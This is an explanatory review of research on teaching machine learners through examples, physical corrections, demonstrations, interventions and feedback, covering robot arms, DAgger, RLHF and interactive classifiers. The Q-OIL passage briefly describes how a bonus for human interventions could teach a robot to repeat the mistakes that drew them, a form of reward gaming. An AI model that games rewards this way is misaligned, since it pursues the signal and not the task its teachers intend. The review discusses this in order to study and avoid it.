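People teach a classifier mainly by choosing its examples. In *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2020) asked 100 online workers to train an image classifier with their phones. Most had heard of machine learning or had a broad idea of what it does. Each worker picked three similar objects at home, such as three bottles or three cereal boxes, and took 30 photos of each. After testing the classifier on new photos, they retrained it from scratch with a second set of training photos, which gave them a chance to correct whatever had gone wrong. They were offered an extra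 $3 if the retrained classifier did better.

Most participants understood that variety matters and changed the distance, angle, place or lighting in their photos, as Hong and colleagues had expected from the way people recognize objects. A few believed that good teaching meant being consistent, and supplied almost identical photos. A classifier trained on thirty nearly identical photos of a cereal box on a kitchen table may fail to recognize the box on a shelf.

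Consistency does matter across objects, but some participants varied their photos of certain objects more than others. If only one of three bottles ever appears outdoors, the classifier can learn to recognize the garden instead of the bottle, even though every photo is labeled correctly.

The more common problem was that most people used the same strategy the second time, even though they had a reasonable idea of what mattered. Their tests included few difficult cases, such as an unusual angle, so participants had little reason to think anything needed fixing.

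### When people step in

People who correct a robot by hand must also decide whether to intervene at all. Algorithms that learn from such corrections usually assume that people step in when the robot is about to make a mistake and otherwise leave it alone. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) tested this assumption with 60 people from a university community. Each watched a robot arm make 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and could push the arm towards a different hole at any time.

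The robot would have succeeded without help in 75% of its attempts for half of the participants, and in only 25% for the other half. The researchers also varied how easy it was to tell where the arm was going. It moved directly to its target, in an exaggerated curve that revealed the target early ("legible" motion), or first towards holes it wasn't going to use.

Wang and colleagues found that people were more likely to withhold necessary corrections from the incompetent robot and more likely to give the competent robot unnecessary ones. They had expected the opposite, that people would trust the competent robot too much and miss its errors, and would correct the incompetent one when it didn't need it. People were also more sensitive to flaws in the competent robot's behaviour when its movements were direct or legible.

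Fatigue may partly explain this, since the incompetent robot needed 48 corrections in 64 attempts and the competent one only 16. People may also have expected less of a robot that kept failing. Either way, treating a lack of correction as approval would be most misleading for the incompetent robot.

Algorithms are also often built on the assumption that people trade precision against physical effort. This assumption was better supported, as participants who put more effort into a correction moved the robot's arm more precisely. The link was weaker for an incompetent robot with legible movements than for one that moved directly.

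### Can teachers tell whether a correction worked?

Teachers could compensate for poor corrections if they noticed that the corrections had failed and tried something else. They can at least judge how well the learner is doing. In a shorter version of the experiment with the preprogrammed dog, Ho and colleagues asked 37 participants to rate the dog's ability after each day. The ratings had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability. Ratings of how much it had improved since the day before were less accurate, at 0.44.

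But participants wrongly attributed the improvement they saw to their own training. The dog ignored everything they did, yet all 37 rated their training above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, with an average of about 5.5. Similarly, a user who corrects a chatbot shortly before the company releases a better version could easily conclude that the correction had worked.

Correcting a system can also lead people to underrate it. In three controlled experiments, people who corrected a system on tasks with an objectively correct answer came to trust it less and think it less accurate, whether or not its accuracy improved in response. Feedback on matters of opinion had no such effect.

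One possible reason is that correcting an error makes it more memorable than a correct answer. The dog trainers could also watch every move on a nine-tile grid, while someone correcting a larger system sees only a small sample of what it does. So if a system seems worse to people after they correct it, that is weak evidence that it has got worse.

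## Why would one correction change behaviour in other cases?

A correction addresses one case. Any effect on other cases depends on which ones the learner assumes are similar to it, so two learners can receive the same accurate correction and behave very differently afterwards.

### A table and a threshold

Suppose a company uses software to pick out expense claims for a manual check. Claims run from £1 to £100 in whole pounds. The software picks out those of £80 or more, but the accountant wants to check all those of £50 or more. She notices that the software let a £60 claim through and marks that claim for checking.

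One version of the software stores a separate answer for each amount, like a table with 100 rows. The correction changes only the row for £60, so a £61 claim still goes through. Another version uses a single threshold and lowers it from £80 to £60, just far enough to fit the correction. This changes the answer for 20 amounts. All 20 changes are right, but claims from £50 to £59 still go through.

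The same assumption can also make a correction affect cases it shouldn't. If the accountant had objected to the £60 claim because it was for wine, the threshold version would start picking out £65 train tickets. The table would make this mistake only for other claims of exactly £60. Neither version could learn a rule about wine, because neither takes account of what the money was spent on.

### How few examples are enough

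A learner's hypothesis space is the set of rules it can represent. The threshold version can represent 101 rules, including one that picks out nothing. The table can represent 2^100, one for every possible set of amounts.

In *On the Complexity of Teaching* (1995), Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns measured how much teaching such a space requires. For each rule, they counted the fewest labeled examples needed to distinguish it from every other rule in the space. The teaching dimension of the space is the largest of these counts.

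A teacher needs at most two examples to specify a threshold on n ordered points, one on each side of the boundary. For instance, "£49 needs no check" and "£50 needs a check" leave only one possible threshold. If the rule could be any subset of the points, she has to label all n. If she leaves out one amount, two rules still fit her labels, one that includes the amount and one that doesn't. For the expense claims, a learner that assumes a threshold needs at most 2 examples, while one that allows any subset needs 100.

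These numbers are for an ideal teacher, who knows the right rule and what kind of rule the learner is looking for. The accountant corrected the £60 claim because she happened to see that error, although it wasn't the most informative one to correct. If she could judge individual claims but couldn't state her limit, the software could ask her each time about a claim in the middle of the remaining range, and would need at most seven answers.

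Large neural networks can represent almost any table of inputs and outputs, but they still generalize because training favours some of the rules that fit the examples over others. It is therefore harder to predict how far a correction will generalize in such a network than in a threshold rule.

### What a push on a robot arm means

Many robot arms give way when a person pushes them and return to their planned path when the person lets go. If the arm is carrying a mug too high above a table, the person has to keep pushing until the mug arrives. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating the push as evidence that the robot was pursuing the wrong goal.

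Their robot scores each possible path by its features, such as its length, its closeness to the table and the angle of the cup. The score is θ · Φ(ξ), where ξ is the path, Φ(ξ) lists its features and θ gives the weight of each one. The robot has the right list of features but not the weights the person wants. The method assumes that people push in a way that roughly improves the path by their own standards, without using more effort than they need to.

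A push at one moment says little about the whole path, so the software first estimates what path the person had in mind. It bends the planned path, ξ_r, in the direction of the push while keeping both ends fixed, which gives the intended path ξ_h. It then updates the weights:

θ_new = θ_old + α [Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)]

The learning rate α sets how much one push can change the weights. If the intended path is closer to the table than the planned one, the weight on closeness to the table increases. The robot then plans a new path with the updated weights.

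One correction can change the robot's behaviour elsewhere because the weights apply to the whole path. In an example from *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a person pushes a robot away from one obstacle, and the robot's new path also stays farther from a second obstacle it hasn't reached yet. In simulation, Losey and colleagues compared a robot that updates its weights after each push with one that only bends its path, which is more like the table of expense claims. The first robot learned to carry a cup around a laptop after four corrections, and the second needed more.

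Bajcsy and colleagues also tested the method with 10 people, all with technical backgrounds but new to this robot. Participants had to make the arm hold a cup upright, carry it lower or keep it away from a laptop. They needed less force and less time when the robot learned from their pushes than when it only gave way. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 when it learned and 1.7 when it did not. They did not find the learning robot more predictable.

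This was an easy test of transfer. In each task the robot had only one weight to learn, the one for the feature that needed correcting, so a push could not teach it anything about any other feature. The experiment also tested only the rest of the movement that the person had interrupted. Bajcsy and colleagues leave open when a robot should apply what it has learned to a new task.

### A push with two effects

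It is hard to change only one thing when pushing a jointed robot arm. Suppose a person wants a robot to carry a cup of coffee lower. She presses down on the arm, which lowers the cup but also tilts it. The table below shows a worked example of the update, using invented numbers and α = 1. Higher values mean a lower or more upright cup.

| | Closeness to table | Uprightness |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 0.2 | 0.9 |
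| Intended path, as estimated from the push | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Difference | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Weight before the push | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weight after updating both features | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Weight after updating only the feature that changed most | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The person saw a real error and pushed in the right direction, but the robot has also learned that keeping the cup upright matters less. Suppose it must then choose between a low path that tilts the cup, with feature values of 0.8 and 0.5, and a higher path that keeps it upright, with values of 0.4 and 0.9. With both weights updated, the low path scores 0.47 and the higher one 0.43, so the robot tilts the cup and may spill the coffee.

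The last row of the table shows the remedy that Bajcsy and colleagues published in 2018. The robot assumes the person wants to change one feature at a time, and updates only the one that the push changed most. In the example, the higher path then has the better score, 0.61 to 0.57, and the cup stays upright. The person can still teach several features, because the robot chooses a feature again at every moment of the push. The features need comparable scales, or the choice would depend on the units.

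Losey and colleagues simulated a person who tends to pull the cup towards their own body while lowering it. On average, this person had to correct the robot at 5.24 moments when it updated every feature, and at 3.56 when it updated one feature at a time. The two methods gave the same result when the simulated person's pushes were perfect.

The results with real people were more mixed. Twelve people, 11 of them with technical backgrounds, taught the arm with each method. In one task the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The researchers told participants which features the robot could learn and how it would update them.

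Updating one feature at a time led to fewer changes in the wrong direction in both tasks. Participants also felt less need to undo lessons they hadn't meant to teach. When both features were wrong, the robot learned more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, it kept the cup's angle closer to correct but learned the height less well. Neither method saved a significant amount of time or force.

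The rule itself may explain the weaker result for height. If the push in the example had changed uprightness by −0.5 instead of −0.2, the robot would have updated only uprightness, which the person hadn't meant to change. The method works when people's unintended changes are smaller than their intended ones.

### When the right goal is missing

Updating one feature at a time can't help if the feature the person cares about isn't on the robot's list. In an example from *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Andreea Bobu and colleagues, 2018), a person pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther away from her, but the robot has no feature for its distance from people. The push also changes the arm's distance from the table, so the robot learns to move closer to the table.

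This problem is called hypothesis-space misspecification, and it occurs when the learner can't represent what the teacher means. Software that considers only amounts, for example, can't represent the accountant's objection to wine. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations* (2023) adds that even a robot with the right feature can misread a push if that feature doesn't work in its current surroundings.

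Repeating a reasonable correction can make a robot more confident in the wrong goal, even if the robot keeps track of its own uncertainty. Suppose it considers only two goals, a low cup and an upright cup, and starts with no preference between them. The person pushes the arm sideways, away from her body. Neither goal explains this well. Say such a push has a probability of 2% if she wants the cup low and 1% if she wants it upright. Because the robot considers no other goals, it calculates a two-in-three chance that she wants the cup low. After five such pushes, the odds are 32 to 1, and the robot is about 97% sure of the wrong goal.

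The low probabilities themselves are a warning sign. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu and colleagues argue that a robot should find the explanation that best fits the person's behaviour and also check how well it fits. They call the result situational confidence, and the robot uses it to decide how much to learn from the correction.

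When the correction is a push, the robot checks whether an easier push would have produced the same change in the features it models. A gentle downward push would have been enough to lower the cup, so a hard sideways one was probably meant to correct something else, and the robot should change its weights little or not at all. In a user study, this check reduced unintended learning.

The check will sometimes dismiss a valid correction, because a clumsy push meant to change the cup's height can look like an attempt to change something else. Effort is also only a rough guide to what people mean, since Wang and colleagues found a weak link between effort and precision.

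Even when the check works, it only stops the robot from learning the wrong lesson. To learn the right one, the robot needs a new feature. The person can teach this feature by guiding the arm from places where it is strong, such as right beside her body, to places where it is weak.

Spoken corrections can have the same limit if software converts them into something narrower. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) turned sentences into small adjustments to a robot's movements, but these adjustments cannot express a correction like "the other bowl".

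### When words reveal more than rewards

A sentence can tell a learner which rules to discard, where a score only tells it how well it did. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, worked out how much difference this makes. In their model, a learner repeatedly tries to solve a problem and receives feedback in words, but never sees the reward that measures its success. They show that it can still learn to succeed under these assumptions:

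- The true description of the problem is in the learner's hypothesis space, and the learner can work out how good any action would be under each hypothesis.
- The learner can check whether a hypothesis is consistent with the feedback.
- The feedback is unbiased, which means that on average no false hypothesis fits it better than the true one.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the consistency check with a coin whose probability of landing heads could be 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The learner guesses heads, and the feedback is "match". This rules out a probability of 0 but leaves the other two possible. A comment that the coin seems to favour tails would give the learner more information than "match" or "miss" alone.

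A problem's transfer eluder dimension measures how hard it is by the longest possible run of informative attempts. An attempt is informative if two hypotheses can both fit the feedback on all earlier attempts and still imply noticeably different scores for this one. Unlike teaching dimension, which counts the examples needed from an ideal teacher, it measures how long a learner could keep finding gaps in what it knows.

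Their main example is a maths solution with L steps and S options per step, where only one combination is correct. The table shows how the dimension grows, ignoring constant factors.

| Feedback on an attempt | Growth | With 5 steps and 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 |
| What the first wrong step should have been | L | 5 |
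| The complete correct solution | constant | 1 |

If the learner knows only whether the whole solution is right, it may have to try every combination of steps. If it also knows where the first mistake is, it can work on one step at a time. If the feedback also includes the correct step, the number of options for that step no longer matters.

Feedback in words has this advantage only when it contains more than a verdict like "Keep it up excellent". Xu and colleagues prove that learning from language feedback is no harder than learning from rewards if the feedback lets the learner distinguish hypotheses at least as well as the rewards would. Random text doesn't meet that condition and makes the dimension infinite.

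In the last row of the table, a complete solution settles the problem in one attempt, but the learner could copy it without learning anything that helps with the next problem. The dimension measures how quickly feedback leads to success on the current problem. Whether the lesson carries over to another problem again depends on which hypotheses connect the two.

Xu and colleagues used this theory to build HELiX, a method that has a language model generate several hypotheses that fit the feedback so far. If one action is best under all of them, the method takes it, and otherwise it tries the most promising one. HELiX did better at Battleship and Minesweeper than the same model using a single line of reasoning. The feedback came from the games, so these results don't show how well the method works when human teachers make mistakes.

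The theory assumes unbiased feedback, which is hard for human teachers to give. It allows for random noise and small errors, but people also consistently miss some kinds of error, such as those in confidently worded answers. Suppose steps 2 and 4 of a solution are both wrong, and a teacher who has overlooked step 2 writes that step 4 is the first mistake. A learner that relies on this will treat step 2 as correct. If the teacher had only said that the solution was wrong, the learner could still have found both mistakes.

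## Do people teach better by demonstrating or by giving feedback?

Demonstrating avoids the misunderstandings that praise can cause, because the teacher only has to do the task well. But a demonstration includes only the situations that a competent person gets into, so a learner who makes one small mistake may end up in a situation the teacher never showed.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives a clear example of the limits of demonstration, from the video game Super Mario Bros. The teacher, a planning program, always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so its demonstrations didn't show what to do right next to one. The learner sometimes ended up there and got stuck. More demonstrations didn't help, because the teacher never got stuck.

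### How mistakes add up

Suppose a learner picks the wrong action 1% of the time in situations the teacher has shown. The table gives the average number of steps that go wrong in a short task and a long one.

| | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The learner recovers from each mistake at once | 0.1 | 1 |
| The learner never recovers from its first mistake | 0.5 | 37 |
| Worst-case limit for plain imitation | 1 | 100 |
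| Worst-case limit for DAgger (u = 1, constant left out) | 0.1 | 1 |

A learner that can't recover does about 70 times worse when the task is ten times as long. The third row comes from a limit that Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010. If ε is the error rate in the teacher's situations, T is the number of steps and each step costs at most 1, then

extra cost of plain imitation ≤ T²ε

For 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the limit is 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100, which doesn't rule out failure at every step.

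Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), in which the teacher also labels the situations that the learner gets itself into:

1. The teacher demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the demonstrations.
2. The learner attempts the task, and the software records every situation it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
3. The teacher labels each of these situations with the action they would have taken.
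4. The software adds the labels to all the earlier data and retrains the learner on everything.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developer keeps the version that performs best in a separate test.

In this method, the limit grows in line with the length of the task:

extra cost of DAgger ≤ uTε + a constant

Here u is the most harm one wrong action can do if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the limit for the 100-step task is 1 plus the constant.

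This guarantee depends on the teacher being able to recover from the learner's mistakes. If a robot drops a glass, nobody can undo it, so u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The training method must also do about as well, averaged over many rounds, as the best single policy would have done. Finally, ε is now that policy's error rate in the situations the learner reached. Those situations may be harder than the ones the teacher would have chosen, so a 1% error rate in demonstrations doesn't guarantee 1% there.

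Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger with a human expert, who taught a program to steer in a racing game where the track floats in space. With plain imitation, the program kept falling off the track no matter how many laps the expert drove. With DAgger, it almost never fell off after 5 rounds of training, and never after 15.

### When demonstrations may be enough

Later theory narrowed the gap. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the error of plain imitation can also grow only linearly with task length. Their result assumes that the teacher always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the learner can represent the teacher's policy and uses the same weights at every step. The learner must also train with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes it for giving a low probability to the teacher's action. Language models normally learn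 from text with this loss.

The proof counts errors by whole attempt instead of by single step. Until the learner first deviates from what the teacher would do, it is in situations the teacher could have reached. The chance that it deviates at some point is therefore the same whether measured on the teacher's runs or its own. The guaranteed upper limit on this chance halves when the number of demonstrations doubles, however long the task is.

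Ignoring constant factors, the number of demonstrations that guaranteed a 1% error rate per step in the older analysis now guarantees that at most 1% of whole attempts contain a deviation. Even if each deviation ruins all 100 steps, an average of one step per attempt is ruined, the same as in the DAgger row of the table.

Foster and colleagues also show that, under these assumptions, no method that consults the teacher during learning can do better in general. Consulting the teacher can still help a learner that needs a separate rule for each step, and the result may not hold for a learner that can't represent the teacher's policy. If the teacher's choices vary randomly, as people's often do, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length, and DAgger has the same problem.

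In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks were no harder to learn by imitation. The teachers were trained programs, so the experiments don't show what happens when a person gives the demonstrations or the labels.

### Human teachers and after-the-fact labels

*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) compared demonstrations with DAgger, first in simulation and then with people.

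In the simulation, a robot had to reach a goal on a 15-by-15 grid while avoiding penalty squares, and 16% of its moves went in the wrong direction by chance. The teacher was a program that knew the best move from every square. Laskey and colleagues averaged the results over 100 random grids.

When the learner was a linear classifier that couldn't represent the teacher's policy, DAgger did better than demonstrations, though neither matched the teacher. When the learner was a more expressive decision tree, up to 100 levels deep, both methods reached the teacher's performance equally fast. They still did when the researchers replaced 30% of the teacher's labels with random ones, although both needed more data. The results fit the later theory, in which DAgger's advantage depends partly on what the learner can represent.

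Ten Berkeley students then taught a real robot arm to push one of four objects at least 10 cm away from the others. The students knew about robotics but not about the learning methods being compared. The learner was a deep neural network that used images from an overhead camera.

Each student taught the robot in both ways. The student first gave 20 demonstrations by steering the arm with a game controller, and both versions of the robot started from these. For one version, the student then gave 40 more demonstrations. For the other, the student watched half-speed videos of 40 attempts by the robot, in two rounds of 20, and used a mouse to mark how the arm should have moved at each moment.

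After 60 runs of training data, the robots taught only by demonstration succeeded in about 60% of tests, while those taught partly by after-the-fact corrections succeeded in about 40%.

Laskey and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that people find it hard to label an action without seeing its effect. Someone steering an arm can see it go slightly too far and adjust, but someone labeling a video has to imagine what each movement would have done. To test this, they asked five of the participants to steer the arm again and then reproduce their own movements with the labeling tool. The labels often didn't match the movements. The correlation was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending or retracting the arm.

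The other suggested cause is that the robot's mistakes put it in situations that required difficult manoeuvres, such as backing away from the objects, which the network had to learn as well as the task itself. The network's errors on held-out data were larger after corrections than after demonstrations (3.4 mm against 2.1 mm), but the corrected runs contained harder situations.

Laskey and colleagues prove that such situations can even make DAgger settle on the wrong policy. Suppose a learner can represent only two policies, "always go left" and "always go right", and has to make three choices in a row. Going left each time is best, but after an accidental slip to the right on the first choice, going right is best for the other two.

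If slips happen to dominate the first few demonstrations, the learner starts by always going right. The teacher then labels each attempt "left, right, right". Every label is correct, but two out of three are for going right, so the learner never changes its policy. More demonstrations would solve the problem, because most would go left throughout. A learner that could represent different choices in different places wouldn't have this problem.

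The robot study suggests that people's labels shouldn't be treated as equivalent to what they would do when in control. It doesn't show that corrections are generally worse than demonstrations, because it had ten participants and one task, and the robot got only two rounds of corrections. In the racing game, the human expert's labels were good enough to teach a simple learner to stay on the track.

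People's labeling errors also follow patterns. In *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021) asked 34 people to label 12 prerecorded simulator drives with steering corrections. The researchers compared these labels with a route planner's steering, then trained software to recognize each person's habits, such as turning the wheel too far or too late. Adjusting for these habits improved the labels by 63%, measured by how close they came to the planner's steering. This figure doesn't measure how well a car trained on the labels would drive.

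### Letting people take control

If people label badly because they can't see the effects of their actions, one remedy is to let them take over. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version of DAgger in which a human expert watches the learner and takes control when the situation looks unsafe. The expert steers back to safety and then returns control to the learner. The software records only what the expert does while in control and adds it to the training data.

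Some versions of DAgger let the teacher act, but they switch control between teacher and learner at random. Kelly and colleagues argue that this makes the controls seem to lag, which leads people to overcorrect. With HG-DAgger, the teacher keeps control until they choose to give it up.

The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Every method started from a policy trained on 10,000 recorded actions, then had five more rounds of training with about 2,000 new actions per round. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or plain imitation. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner was in control more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the expert's labels had worsened.

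Kelly and colleagues also tried the methods on a real car with simulated obstacles. HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and plain imitation had one collision and left the road six times. They consider this too little data for firm conclusions.

When teachers take over, they get feedback from the controls again, but the training data then depends on what they notice. If a teacher overlooks an error, HG-DAgger doesn't record it as approved, but it doesn't learn to fix it either. The method is also unsuitable when people can't recognize danger and react quickly.

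Later methods have changed how people step in and how much the learner relies on them. In *Compliant Residual DAgger*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) let people nudge a robot while it keeps working, instead of taking over completely. The robot then learns a small adjustment to its existing policy.

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) questioned in *Q-OIL* whether a robot should imitate people's interventions at all. Eight people supervised a simulated robot while it learned three tasks. To judge the interventions, the researchers trained a separate policy for each task and used its estimates of how promising each situation was.

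Participants tended to step in after the robot's progress had stalled for a while, rather than after a single bad move, so the original mistake may have come earlier and gone uncorrected. Their corrections were also further from the best action than human demonstrations were. Some corrections followed a different strategy from the one the robot was developing, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. Either strategy can work, but a robot that imitates a mixture of the two may not carry out either one properly.

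Q-OIL therefore uses corrections mainly to suggest actions for the robot to try. The robot learns by trial and error from a separate reward for completing the task, and gets a small bonus for the actions a person took while in control. It also weakly imitates those actions.

The bonus could teach the robot to repeat the mistakes that made a person step in, because reinforcement learning normally passes value back to earlier actions. The robot would then be like the dogs that walked in circles to collect praise. Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two estimates of value, one with the bonus and one without, and using only the second to work out what future situations are worth.

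In a test with four people and two simulated tasks, Q-OIL did better than five other methods, including HG-DAgger. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute HG-DAgger's weaker results to its reliance on imperfect corrections. On a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts. The strongest alternative, which combined imitation with reinforcement learning, never completed the task. But Q-OIL needs a signal showing whether the robot has succeeded, which many everyday tasks don't provide.

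Demonstrations and interventions can also complement each other. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, describes clothes-folding experiments in which additional expert demonstrations helped less and less, while interventions at points where the robot failed kept improving its performance. In such a case, it makes sense to demonstrate first and then correct the remaining mistakes.

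### Other kinds of feedback

Teachers can do more than demonstrate or correct actions. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (2021), Koppol and colleagues distinguish showing, categorizing, sorting and evaluating. To teach a robot to tidy shelves, a person could tidy one, say which items belong together, rank several tidied shelves or give one a score. A survey by Cui and colleagues from the same year links the choice of method to the teacher's experience and the quality of the data. A kind of feedback that is informative in theory may be of little use if people find it tiring or do it badly.

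In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz and colleagues compared six kinds of feedback on ten simulated control tasks, such as running and driving. They trained a reward model on each kind and a learner on each reward model. The six kinds were:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- choices between two stretches of behaviour
- demonstrations
- corrections
- descriptions, which gave a value to a group of similar situations and actions
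- choices between two such groups.

All of this feedback was simulated. The software calculated ratings, choices and descriptions from the task's true reward, and took demonstrations and corrections from well-trained programs. It discarded any correction that didn't improve on the original behaviour.

Descriptions and choices between groups generally gave the best results, although demonstrations worked best for a simulated swimmer. When the researchers added random errors, descriptions still worked well, but ratings and choices between stretches of behaviour became less accurate guides to the true reward. Combining all six kinds of feedback matched the best single kind on one task but did no better than average on another.

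These results show that choices between two outputs aren't always the most informative feedback, even though they are the usual kind for language models. The results don't show which kind people should give. Each simulated description was the average true reward of a group of situations, which a person would find hard to calculate. The researchers also added errors of a similar size to every kind of feedback, but people may be much better at some kinds than others. Metz and colleagues call for studies with people to measure this.

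### Imitation and reward in language models

Language models can learn from demonstrations through supervised fine-tuning, by imitating written answers. Like DAgger, RLHF and other forms of reinforcement learning train the model on situations it created itself, including those that follow its own mistakes. If reinforcement learning works better than imitation, the reason may be that the model trains on these situations, rather than the kind of feedback it gets.

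*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF on summarizing and following instructions. RLHF generalized better to new inputs, especially those that differed more from the training data, but it made the answers less varied. For summaries, the reward model was trained on people's choices. RLHF started from a model already trained on demonstrations, so the result supports using feedback in addition to demonstrations, not instead of them.

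Chu and colleagues made a stronger claim in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), where SFT means supervised fine-tuning. In one task, a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better under the new rule, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning tended to keep applying the old one. Similar differences appeared in a navigation task and when the researchers changed what the images looked like. Supervised fine-tuning was still a useful first stage, because it taught the model to answer in a consistent format.

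In these experiments, a program set the reward by checking whether the answer was right, so the model was never rewarded for a wrong answer that sounded confident. The results are evidence for learning from reliable rewards, and they may not hold for rewards based on people's ratings.

A reply, *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), argues that the training examples were partly responsible for the poor generalization. If every example has the same instructions, the model can do well in training without using them. In tests on the card game and the puzzle Sokoban, supervised fine-tuning generalized well to new rules when the training instructions varied. Adding worked reasoning to the examples helped with harder problems, and the two changes together matched or beat reinforcement learning.

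Reinforcement learning may still preserve a model's earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning does. Shenfeld and colleagues found this in *RL's Razor* (2025), even when both methods reached similar performance on the new task. They attribute the difference to the model learning from its own answers, which favours solutions close to what it already does. Training on demonstrations written by someone else can move the model much further from its previous behaviour, including in ways unrelated to the new task.

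## Do corrections to classifiers and robots carry over to new cases?

People tend to judge a correction by whether it fixed the error in front of them, which is a poor predictor of how the system will do on other cases. In one study of a text classifier, people's changes raised the score they could see but didn't improve results on new texts. Robots have a similar problem. Three systems from 2026 differ mainly in what they store after a correction: a movement, a condition for using it, or a general rule.

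### Fixing what is on the screen

In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) asked 25 people to improve a classifier that judged whether movie reviews were positive or negative. The participants were university students and researchers who had taken a machine learning course or built models themselves. The classifier had learned from 400 reviews and based its judgements on about 6,460 words and short phrases.

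Each participant went through 56 of the most informative words. For each word, the screen showed ten snippets from reviews that used it, along with the classifier's scores with and without it. If the participant called the word irrelevant, the software removed it and retrained the classifier before showing the next one. Participants removed about half of the words.

The scores on the screen came from 100 other reviews, called the development set. The researchers kept a further 2,500 reviews for a final test. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of the classifier's positive labels that are correct with the share of positive reviews it finds. A perfect score is 1.

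| | F1 before the changes | F1 after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Development reviews (score visible to participants) | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| Test reviews (score hidden) | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The drop on the test reviews could be due to chance (p = 0.23). Some participants ended up with a better classifier, though even their scores went up and down before the end, and Wu and colleagues couldn't find anything that distinguished these participants from the others.

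The visible score could rise without a real improvement because chance patterns can matter in a sample of only 100 reviews. Suppose the classifier has learned that "popcorn" is a weak sign of a good film, but three of the four development reviews that mention popcorn happen to be negative. Removing the word fixes one or two visible errors, so the user concludes that it is irrelevant, though it may still be a weak sign of a good film among thousands of other reviews. A long series of such decisions overfits the classifier to the 100 reviews, which means it learns quirks of those reviews that don't hold elsewhere.

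Participants, however, were influenced about three times as much by how positive or negative a word sounded as by its score. In a companion experiment with made-up scores, 100 online workers decided in much the same way. Wu and colleagues suspect that people can't form a full picture of a dataset from their own knowledge and scores seen one at a time.

They also ran 97,200 simulations with different classifiers, datasets and ways of choosing changes. One simulated user worked much as a person correcting errors might. It took the document the classifier had misjudged most badly, changed the classifier's word list until the answer was right, and kept the changes if the development score rose. None of the three strategies reliably improved results on test data. Changes tended to help slightly when the classifier had 500 labeled texts and to do harm when it had 5,000. With more data, a classifier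 has less to gain from a person's guess about a single word.

These results apply only to corrections in which people keep or remove words. Participants couldn't label more reviews or explain what the classifier had misunderstood. Wu and colleagues suggest that labeling more data may be a better use of people's time.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A person can also mislead a system by agreeing with it. If software shows a person its estimate before asking for their opinion, the answer partly reflects that estimate. If the software then treats the answer as independent evidence, it counts its training data twice.

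*User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2017) tested a remedy with 48 university students and researchers and analyzed the results from 45. The software had to predict the star ratings of kitchen products from the text of customer reviews. It had 500 reviews to learn from and 824 words and phrases to consider, so people's knowledge of English had a good chance of helping. Participants used sliders to show how likely each of 70 keywords was to be relevant. The sliders started at the software's own estimates for 22 participants and at zero for the other 23.

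The software's estimate for "best" was 89%. Participants who saw this answered 90% on average, while those who didn't answered 80%. In odds, 89% is about 8 to 1 and 90% is 9 to 1. If the software treats the 90% as independent evidence, it multiplies these odds and gets about 73 to 1, or nearly 99%, although the participants who saw its estimate had added almost nothing to it.

The remedy is to divide the odds in the person's answer by the odds they saw:

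strength of the person's own evidence = odds of their answer / odds of the software's estimate

For "best", this calculation gives about 1.1, where 1 means no new information. For "recommend", the software's estimate was 16%, but participants who saw it answered 74% on average. The same calculation gives about 15, so this answer adds a lot of information.

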